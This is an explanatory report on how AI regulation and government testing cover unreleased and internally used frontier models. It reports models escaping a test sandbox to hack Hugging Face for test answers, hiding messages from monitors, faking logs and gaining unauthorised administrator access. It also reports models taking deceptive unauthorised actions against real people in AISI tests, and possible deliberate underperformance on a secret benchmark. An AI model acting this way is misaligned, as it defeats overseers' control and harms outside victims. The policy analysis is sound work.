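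### What university researchers lack

University researchers usually buy access to frontier models like any other customer. They don't get the weights, the unfiltered versions or the computing power available to the developers' own scientists.

Cost is an obstacle even for small projects. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), a programming-languages student describes using Claude Opus 4.7 to translate a paper's proofs into Lean. The work used so many tokens that the student needed a Claude Max subscription, which someone else paid for. *Clawristotle*, which combined several commercial AI tools, lists API costs of about $6,300 for one Lean-verified theorem and $15,000 for another.

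Developers can work on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude finished its proof in 11 days, although mathematicians had expected the job to take years. The company said the project used about 6 billion output tokens, which alone would cost $240,000 at Fable 5.2's standard price of $40 per million. The model used was roughly as capable as Fable 5.1, which went on sale in September, so a rich university could have attempted something similar.

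Access was a greater obstacle than cost for the August result on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude produced 31 million output tokens in that work, which would cost about $1,240 at the same price. Many mathematics departments could afford that, but the model was unreleased, so none could buy it.

These gaps make replication harder. Researchers can't rerun an unreleased model to check whether its result was luck. They can run a commercial model as often as they can afford, but the product may change between tests. Suppose a doctor had put 100 questions about laboratory results to Fable 5 in July 2026 and again at the end of August. Anthropic relaxed the biology filters on 7 August, so the fallback model would probably have answered many of the questions in July, while Fable itself would probably have answered most of them in August. The doctor might conclude that Fable had improved when only the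 filters had changed.

Researchers who have a model's weights can keep an exact copy, study its internal workings and repeat a test years later. Open-weight models allow this, but they are some months behind the frontier, and findings from them may not apply to stronger closed models. When a developer filters the public version of a model, researchers who have only that version can't measure how well the underlying model can answer questions on a blocked subject, and have to rely on the developer's own tests.

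Good records make research with commercial models easier to follow. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph of one paper as human- or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts. Readers can see which ideas came from GPT-5 and which from him. Repeating his prompts may not produce the same answers, because a model's output varies and companies retire old versions.

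### Schemes to widen access

The Energy Department has promised to open parts of the Genesis platform to qualified researchers outside its laboratories. In February 2026, it also launched a consortium that universities can join. According to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), members can take part in working groups on AI models, data, computing and robotics, and get help finding partners and funding. These steps could reduce the shortage of computing power for those who get in, but wouldn't give them the weights of commercial models, which the department doesn't own.

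Developers' vetting programmes for cybersecurity and biology let participants study subjects that filters block in the public product, but they don't provide the weights either.

OpenAI has promised to release the raw data behind its refutation, which would help mathematicians see how the model reached the proof but wouldn't let them try the model on their own problems. Paturi told AFP that publishing a proof is important but doesn't provide equal access to the tools that produced it.

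Developers could narrow this gap without releasing a model early. They could let outside mathematicians submit unsolved problems, run the unreleased model on all of them and publish every attempt, including the failures. Outsiders would then know how often the model succeeds on problems its developer did not choose.

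## Which uses the law covers

Developers have made most of their disclosures about unreleased models voluntarily. A legal duty applies only after a trigger, which is an event named in the law. For AI models, the trigger may be training with more than a set amount of computing power, using the model internally, making it available to someone else, or placing it on the market.

Which channels a law covers depends on the event that triggers its duties. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, gives it to its own researchers in February, shares it with 50 banks in April and sells it to the public in June. A duty triggered by training applies from January, one triggered by internal use from February, one triggered by making the model available to others from April, and one triggered by public sale from June. If the company decides in March to keep the model for itself, the last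 two duties never apply.

The EU's AI Act and the state laws of California and New York combine several of these triggers. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, Mission Local reports, and government testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary for developers.

The laws also set different computing thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties for models, if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. California's threshold is 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations would therefore exceed only the European threshold.

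### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. They are triggered by "placing on the market", which means supplying a model for use in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The supplier does not have to charge for the model or offer it to everyone, so a restricted release to three European banks counts. The rules for systems are also triggered by "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use".

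Article 2(3) excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A company that supplies a European army with a version of its consumer model still has duties for the consumer product. An excluded system can also come back under the Act if it is used for a civilian purpose, such as when an army lends its image-analysis software to a civilian rescue service to look for lost hikers.

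The law has two exclusions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that the first exclusion applies to a model built for safety experiments, but not to a commercial model that helps a company develop its next product. By the same reasoning, a physics laboratory that trains a model only to study plasma is exempt, but if it buys a Claude subscription instead, Anthropic keeps its duties as the supplier.

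Purely internal use is the hardest case. The model rules mention only placing on the market, but under Recital 97 in the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should also count as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. Companies usually have to connect an internal model to tools and data before staff can work with it, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in operational use.

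They may be too confident, because the same recital also exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This exemption would cover a model that sorts old meeting notes, but probably not one that writes training data for the company's next commercial release, although the company could argue that its engineers would have managed without it.

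It is also unclear whether a company has put a model into service in the EU if its employees use the model only in San Francisco, though the Act can apply to a foreign system if people in the EU use its output. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the key boundaries.

### What the code of practice adds

The general-purpose AI code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. They also agree to report serious incidents, even with a model they never release, if the Act covers that model.

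The code's most detailed document is the Model Report, which a developer sends to the European Commission's AI Office when it places a model on the market. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a requirement that the report describe the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The AI Office can therefore learn how a developer used a model internally, but usually not until release. Kwon and Casper write that when a model stays inside the company, regulators mainly get the developer's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures.

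Signatories also define their own levels of risk and decide which risks are acceptable. A developer could apply weaker safeguards in its own offices if it decides they are a safer setting than the open market.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, deals explicitly with internal use. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is for the third party to develop or evaluate the model. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one.

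Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have further duties that start before deployment. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how they assess risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades their oversight, and how they protect the weights of unreleased models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

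These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public, but late amendments removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

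The revenue threshold leaves a gap. A start-up could train a very large model with investors' money, use it only for its own research and sell nothing. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not need a framework or have to send summaries. Those two duties would apply from the year after its annual revenue exceeded $500 million.

Developers write their own frameworks, so they have a large influence on what counts as a breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were only for models that could work autonomously for long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability, Fortune (2026) reported. The company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should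 have clarified any ambiguous rules before the release.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original article with a text much closer to California's law, so accounts of the 2025 version are a poor guide to what developers will have to do.

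The amended law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. The word "developed" means it can cover a model that nobody outside the company uses. Kwon and Casper found its provisions on internal use nearly identical to those of SB 53, with the same confidential summaries for the state. It goes further than SB 53 by requiring large developers to register with an office in the Department of Financial Services, renew their registration every two years, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But it has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections. The new office and the state's attorney general will share enforcement, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

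### One model in five channels

Suppose a large Californian developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 calculations and signed the EU code. It uses the model internally, then supplies the same weights to vetted firms, consumers, a US national laboratory and the US Army. The table shows the developer's main duties in each channel in December 2026.

| Channel | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
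|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Uncertain; depends on where staff use the model and whether the use is "purely internal" | Published framework and confidential risk summaries |
| Vetted firms | Risk assessment and a Model Report if any firm receives it in the EU | Public transparency report when the first firm gets access |
| Consumers | The same duties, if the developer sells it in the EU | No new report unless it has substantially modified the model |
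| US national laboratory | None from use that stays outside the EU | A transparency report if this is the model's first deployment; federal exceptions may apply |
| US Army | None; the Act excludes exclusively military use | As for the laboratory, but the federal exceptions clearly apply |

In every channel, the developer must also report critical safety incidents to California. From January, it will have similar duties in New York if it develops or operates the model there.

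California law requires the report at the first restricted release, no matter how few firms take part. For example, if Mythos Preview was above the computing threshold, Anthropic had to publish a report by 7 April 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing, rather than in June, when a model of that class became available to the public. By 7 April, staff had already been using Mythos Preview for 42 days. Because summaries are due every three months, staff could use a model for that long without it appearing in one.

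SB 53 has two exceptions for federal work. "Lawful activity of the federal government" does not count as a catastrophic risk, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer that supplies a new model to the US Army before anyone else must still report on the model, although it can redact details for national security. It does not have to assess the danger of the Army's lawful operations. The exceptions do not cover other countries' forces, so a risk from the British Army's use of the same model could count as catastrophic.

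The national laboratory is a less clear case because contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's laboratories, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether a contractor's experiment is an activity of the federal government. If the laboratory were a European public one, its supplier would have placed the model on the EU market, and the research exclusion would not apply because the supplier did not build the model solely for science.

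None of these duties lets a regulator control how the Army uses the model. The limits on that use come mainly from contracts and military policy, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

### Gaps in the coverage of internal use

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in these laws: unclear scope, assessments that fall behind as internal models change, and regulators' dependence on what developers tell them. The statutes support most of this criticism, though some of its details need correcting.

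The paper objects that neither state defines what it means to use a model "extensively" inside a company. In SB 53, this word affects less than the paper suggests. A developer's framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively, so the company can choose when that review happens. But the duty to send summaries covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use, extensive or not, so a developer can't withhold a completed assessment by calling the use a small trial.

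The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, would require developers to give the government their code, training data and weights on request. Its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as release outside the developer's custody. Tying this sanction to release could undermine the broad duty to disclose, because a company that never intended to release its model would have little reason to fear the ban.

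The second criticism concerns change between assessments. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains a little each day and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change seemed large enough to report. SB 53 lets the developer decide when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. The problem may be worse than the paper suggests, because the paper treats the summaries as quarterly, while the statute lets a developer set another reasonable schedule.

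The EU code handles change somewhat better because it names events that can require a new Model Report, such as access to additional tools. But the developer still judges whether the change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety.

Regulators' lack of information is the most serious of the three problems. SB 53 requires summaries but not the tests behind them, and it creates no procedure for checking their accuracy. California has no register of the companies the law covers. New York's register will list companies but not their internal models. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at a hearing in August, according to Mission Local. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical incidents, but the report need not cover the summaries of internal risk.

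European regulators may be better informed than the paper implies. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. The developer can learn this during training, long before release. The notice may not help with a model the developer keeps out of Europe, and it contains little information about how staff will use the model.

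California has since tried to make outside checks easier. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 create a framework for independent AI audits and a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing triggers on what a model does, such as performing work the company depends on or accessing sensitive infrastructure. This would cover the riskiest uses, but regulators would again have to rely on developers to report them. A threshold for the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it would also cover some harmless uses, since a company might spend as much computing power on summarising old emails as on designing its next model.

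### The Hugging Face attack

A July 2026 cyberattack tested California's law. OpenAI was measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their closed test environment to outside software libraries, and used it to reach the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to their test.

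The state decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law requires a report if a loss of control or a theft of weights causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk results in actual harm. Nobody reported injuries or damage on that scale.

A report is also due if a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED attributes the lack of a reporting duty partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. That exclusion is narrower than the article suggests, because it covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked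 parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion didn't apply. The state could still have been right that no report was due if the deception did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

The attack also shows that outsiders can sometimes detect problems caused by internal use. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. But a law that relies on victims to report attacks can't prevent the first one, and many failures inside a company have no outside victim.

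### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing protections during tests and, for weeks before the July attack, missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight.

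The complaint describes other incidents, including one in which agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

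Bonta brought claims under two much older and broader laws than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither has a computing threshold or requires the developer to have deployed the model, so the state can challenge OpenAI's testing without proving that the attack was a critical safety incident. SB 53 could still matter, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

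The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might count violations differently, particularly for misleading statements, but court-ordered changes to testing would probably matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

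OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also pointed to technical reports it had published and safeguards it had strengthened. No court has ruled on the allegations. Any remedy the state wins will come after the attack, whereas officials might have learned of earlier escapes if reporting them had been mandatory.

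The dispute also shows the limits of demanding information after an incident. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and did not fully account for the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the office. Regular reports with required contents would leave less room for such disagreements.

### What developers could disclose

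Charnock and colleagues propose questions that such a report could answer. The questions cover any model that does important work inside a developer, including models on public sale, which the usual definition of internal deployment leaves out. The broader definition makes more sense for assessing risk, because a model keeps its access to the company's training systems when it goes on sale.

The proposed disclosures fall into four groups:

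- Capabilities: how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the computing power used to run models inside the company goes to them.
- Usage: which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews.
- Safety measures: which monitoring is in place and whether anyone has tried to defeat it.
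- Governance: who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They cite earlier proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, where Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney recommended in 2025 that developers report regularly on their internal models and that outsiders evaluate or oversee those models. Charnock and colleagues mainly add a list of what the reports should contain.

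Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A competitor could infer a new training run from a sudden change in computing use, or copy an unusual way of using models in research. News that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could push others to do the same. Details of monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it.

Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only summaries, sometimes after a delay, and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. Kwon and Casper point out that other industries already share sensitive information with regulators. US nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

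These arrangements protect trade secrets better than they provide security. A regulator that holds several companies' monitoring plans becomes an attractive target for spies, and confidentiality agreements don't prevent hacking. This risk is a good reason to let inspectors read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises instead of sending copies to the state. But it does little to justify hiding whether a more capable model exists or what kind of work it does, because neither fact would help anyone get past a monitor.

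Some companies may also fear embarrassment. If a report shows that nobody reviews most changes to a training process, even someone reading it in confidence may object. Charnock and colleagues accept that summaries can't remove this risk, but argue that developers benefit from finding such problems before they cause an accident. A developer racing its competitors may disagree, so voluntary reports are likely to leave out the most worrying practices.

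## Government testing before release

Government testers can examine a model themselves, often before its public release, whereas under laws that depend on developers' reports, officials see only what a company writes down. Testers in the United States and Britain work by agreement with developers, and neither country's scheme gives them the legal power to demand a model or block its release.

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA) has led the assessment of models' hacking abilities since June 2026. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023.

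### What testers get and what they look for

Testers want versions of a model without the usual filters because they may otherwise end up measuring the fallback model. The agreements CAISI signed in May 2026 allow developers to supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The agreements cover testing before and after release.

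Removing the filters makes the tests riskier. In July 2026, AISI turned off key cybersecurity classifiers and gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They invented identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI traced the actions to a few connected behaviours and began building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

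AISI tests models' abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and the strength of their safeguards. It grades hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Models' success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. To test safeguards, staff time how long they need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's rules. A longer search shows that a safeguard has improved, but it cannot prove that the safeguard will hold. The search time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, but every system they tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

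AI agents are harder to test than chatbots because a correct result can hide a serious mistake along the way. An agent might book the right flight after entering someone else's card details on the wrong website. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that testers have to look at every step an agent took (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). No standard process for this exists yet.

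AISI works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds, and it publishes some of its results, including its evaluation of Mythos Preview. Under the American order of June 2026, agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell the public anything.

### How long testers have a model

Developers and governments often confirm that testing took place but don't say how long it lasted. The table shows what is public about several models released in 2026.

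| Model | Tester | Access before general release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | US government | Review began before the restricted launch on 26 June; general release came 13 days later |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | US government | Yes, but the length is not public |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Yes, but the length is not public |
| Mythos 5.1 | AISI | None before the restricted launch on 1 September |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | AISI | Reportedly none before the launch on 22 September |
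| Gemini 4 Argon | AISI | Tests were under way on 12 October; the start date is not public |

The dates for GPT-5.6 are the most precise, but they don't show how long officials had the model. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) dates the general release to 9 July, and officials may have finished their tests well before then.

The American order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a company that hands over a model two days before its trusted partners get it would still comply with the order's wording. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a review could be too short to identify the risks.

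Testers may also see a model late in its development. Nolan reports that officials asked companies for versions as close to launch as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the product customers will use, but the developer's staff may already have used the model for weeks before testers receive it.

### From a reporting duty to voluntary testing

For about a year, some US developers had to share their own test results with the federal government. In January 2024 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make certain developers report safety information to the Commerce Department before releasing a model, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The department would not name the companies, so secrecy about participants predates the current scheme. President Trump rescinded the underlying order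 on 20 January 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary testing agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

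Four weeks later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The administration had previously resisted measures that it thought might slow AI development. An article on Mondaq (2026) attributes the change to models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities by themselves.

### What section 3 of the order does

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmark to test models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

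The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a consulting role in designing the scheme, but the order doesn't require the NSA to consult it about particular models. CAISI, which had tested models since 2024, therefore has no guaranteed say in which ones qualify.

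The scheme then works as follows for a developer that chooses to take part:

1. While the model is still in development, the company can ask the government whether it meets the threshold. The company can't work this out alone because the benchmark is secret.
2. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days. The two sides agree limits on use and disclosure, along with protection for the company's intellectual property.
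3. The company and the government together select trusted partners for early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

By contrast, Anthropic itself had selected the first partners for Project Glasswing. Joint selection gives officials some influence over which banks, utilities and software companies get a head start on competitors as well as attackers.

The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerously good at designing toxins would not meet it, though CAISI could still examine the model under its own agreements.

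### Whether testers can stop a release

Section 3 ends with a statement that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. This prevents officials from using the section to create a licensing system, but it does not cancel their powers under other laws, such as those used for the export control directive against Anthropic in June.

The US government issued the directive after the model's release, in response to Amazon's findings. This shows that the government can remove a model from the market, but not that it would do so because of an unfavourable government test.

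Officials can also ask a company to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6 two weeks after the directive against Anthropic. No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had good reason to cooperate because it had just seen a competitor lose its newest product. The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a company that felt officials were using the tests to pressure it would have to sue under some other law.

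Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. That describes the case of GPT-5.6 fairly well, since OpenAI waited for a clearance it did not legally need, but it is a poor description for open-weight models, which the scheme appears to leave out.

### The unpublished framework

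The White House finished its framework for the scheme around the start of August and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

Most public information about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but that one person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Several kinds of officials would review the models. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Some companies that publish weights feared that customers would prefer closed models that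 appeared to have government approval.

Nolan also cites an Axios report that reviewers would hold models in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit employees' access. She takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use for up to a month, which almost no other rule does. But the order requires protection against insider risks while the government has a model, so the limit may apply to government employees instead. The published text would show which employees are meant.

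Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued for the text on 1 September to enforce a freedom-of-information request from August. Allen (2026) argues on the organisation's behalf, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers got them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

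In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld everything it had found, 30 records with a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter:

| Records | Pages | Dates | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security; cybersecurity information law; internal deliberations |
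| Draft executive order, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; cybersecurity information law; commercial confidentiality |

According to the index, the messages identify partners the government had cleared for access to a covered model before release, so officials were using the selection process, not just designing it. The first message dates from the day before OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6, which suggests a connection, though the index doesn't name the model. The government also says the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted by companies. Developers therefore still seem to propose the candidates, which may favour their existing customers.

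### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped, and that by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The centre also lacks a full-time director. The one hired in April lost the job within days, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now acting director as well. That person has less time to resist political pressure than a full-time director would.

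Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others quoted by the Associated Press think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. The accounts of informal reporting come from anonymous former officials and include no example of an altered finding. However, outsiders are much less likely to notice an altered finding while the centre publishes no reports.

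### The case for secrecy and a proposal for independent checks

Some secrecy is easy to defend. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could show criminals which attacks to try, and a developer that knew the benchmark's questions could train its model to fail them and avoid designation. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which it may want to use for attack as well as defence. Officials would naturally keep such plans private.

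This last argument makes outside checks more important. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, so it has an interest in the capabilities it assesses. It has said it wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), though its deputy director would not say which companies take part. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but the framework is secret, so the public can't tell whether those limits would stop the NSA from using a model in its own operations during the review.

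The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part for release. That is plausible for the test questions but less plausible for basic definitions. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials could withhold the dangerous details and still publish what counts as a covered model and the criteria for assessing it. Journalists have already reported that the scheme excludes open-weight models, and an attacker gains little from knowing this.

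The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check the secret parts without publishing them. The paper objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the process to catch errors. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings and qualified staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

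Under the proposal, NIST would also work with the NSA and CISA to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional electricity company could then check whether running part of the grid qualifies it, even if the list of approved partners remained secret.

These assessors would be independent of AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work. They would be less independent of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of them. They could probably catch a badly designed test, but might hesitate to challenge a designation that their main customer wanted. An extra assessment would also use some of the review period, which is at most 30 days. The proposal would still be an improvement, and publishing the partner criteria would take very little effort.

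Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would go further by placing oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Its inspectors could probably explain their decisions in public more easily than the NSA, but they would still need classified help to test the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

### Britain loses access and gets it back

AISI has more money and publishes more than its American counterpart, but it depends on foreign companies for almost everything it tests because Britain has no major AI developer of its own. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements.

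Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access, although it had given access to similar bodies in the United States. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

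On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, either American testers finished testing Astra before AISI received it, or officials did not apply the policy consistently.

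It is less clear why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the exclusion to the White House's request, while ITPro treats the two as separate events. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. The US government probably played some part, since Anthropic needed to work with it to extend access abroad.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied for this access, and said a recent summit with King Charles had helped ministers and technology executives reach an understanding. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to models more widely, and that Narayan did not name every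 model it was now testing.

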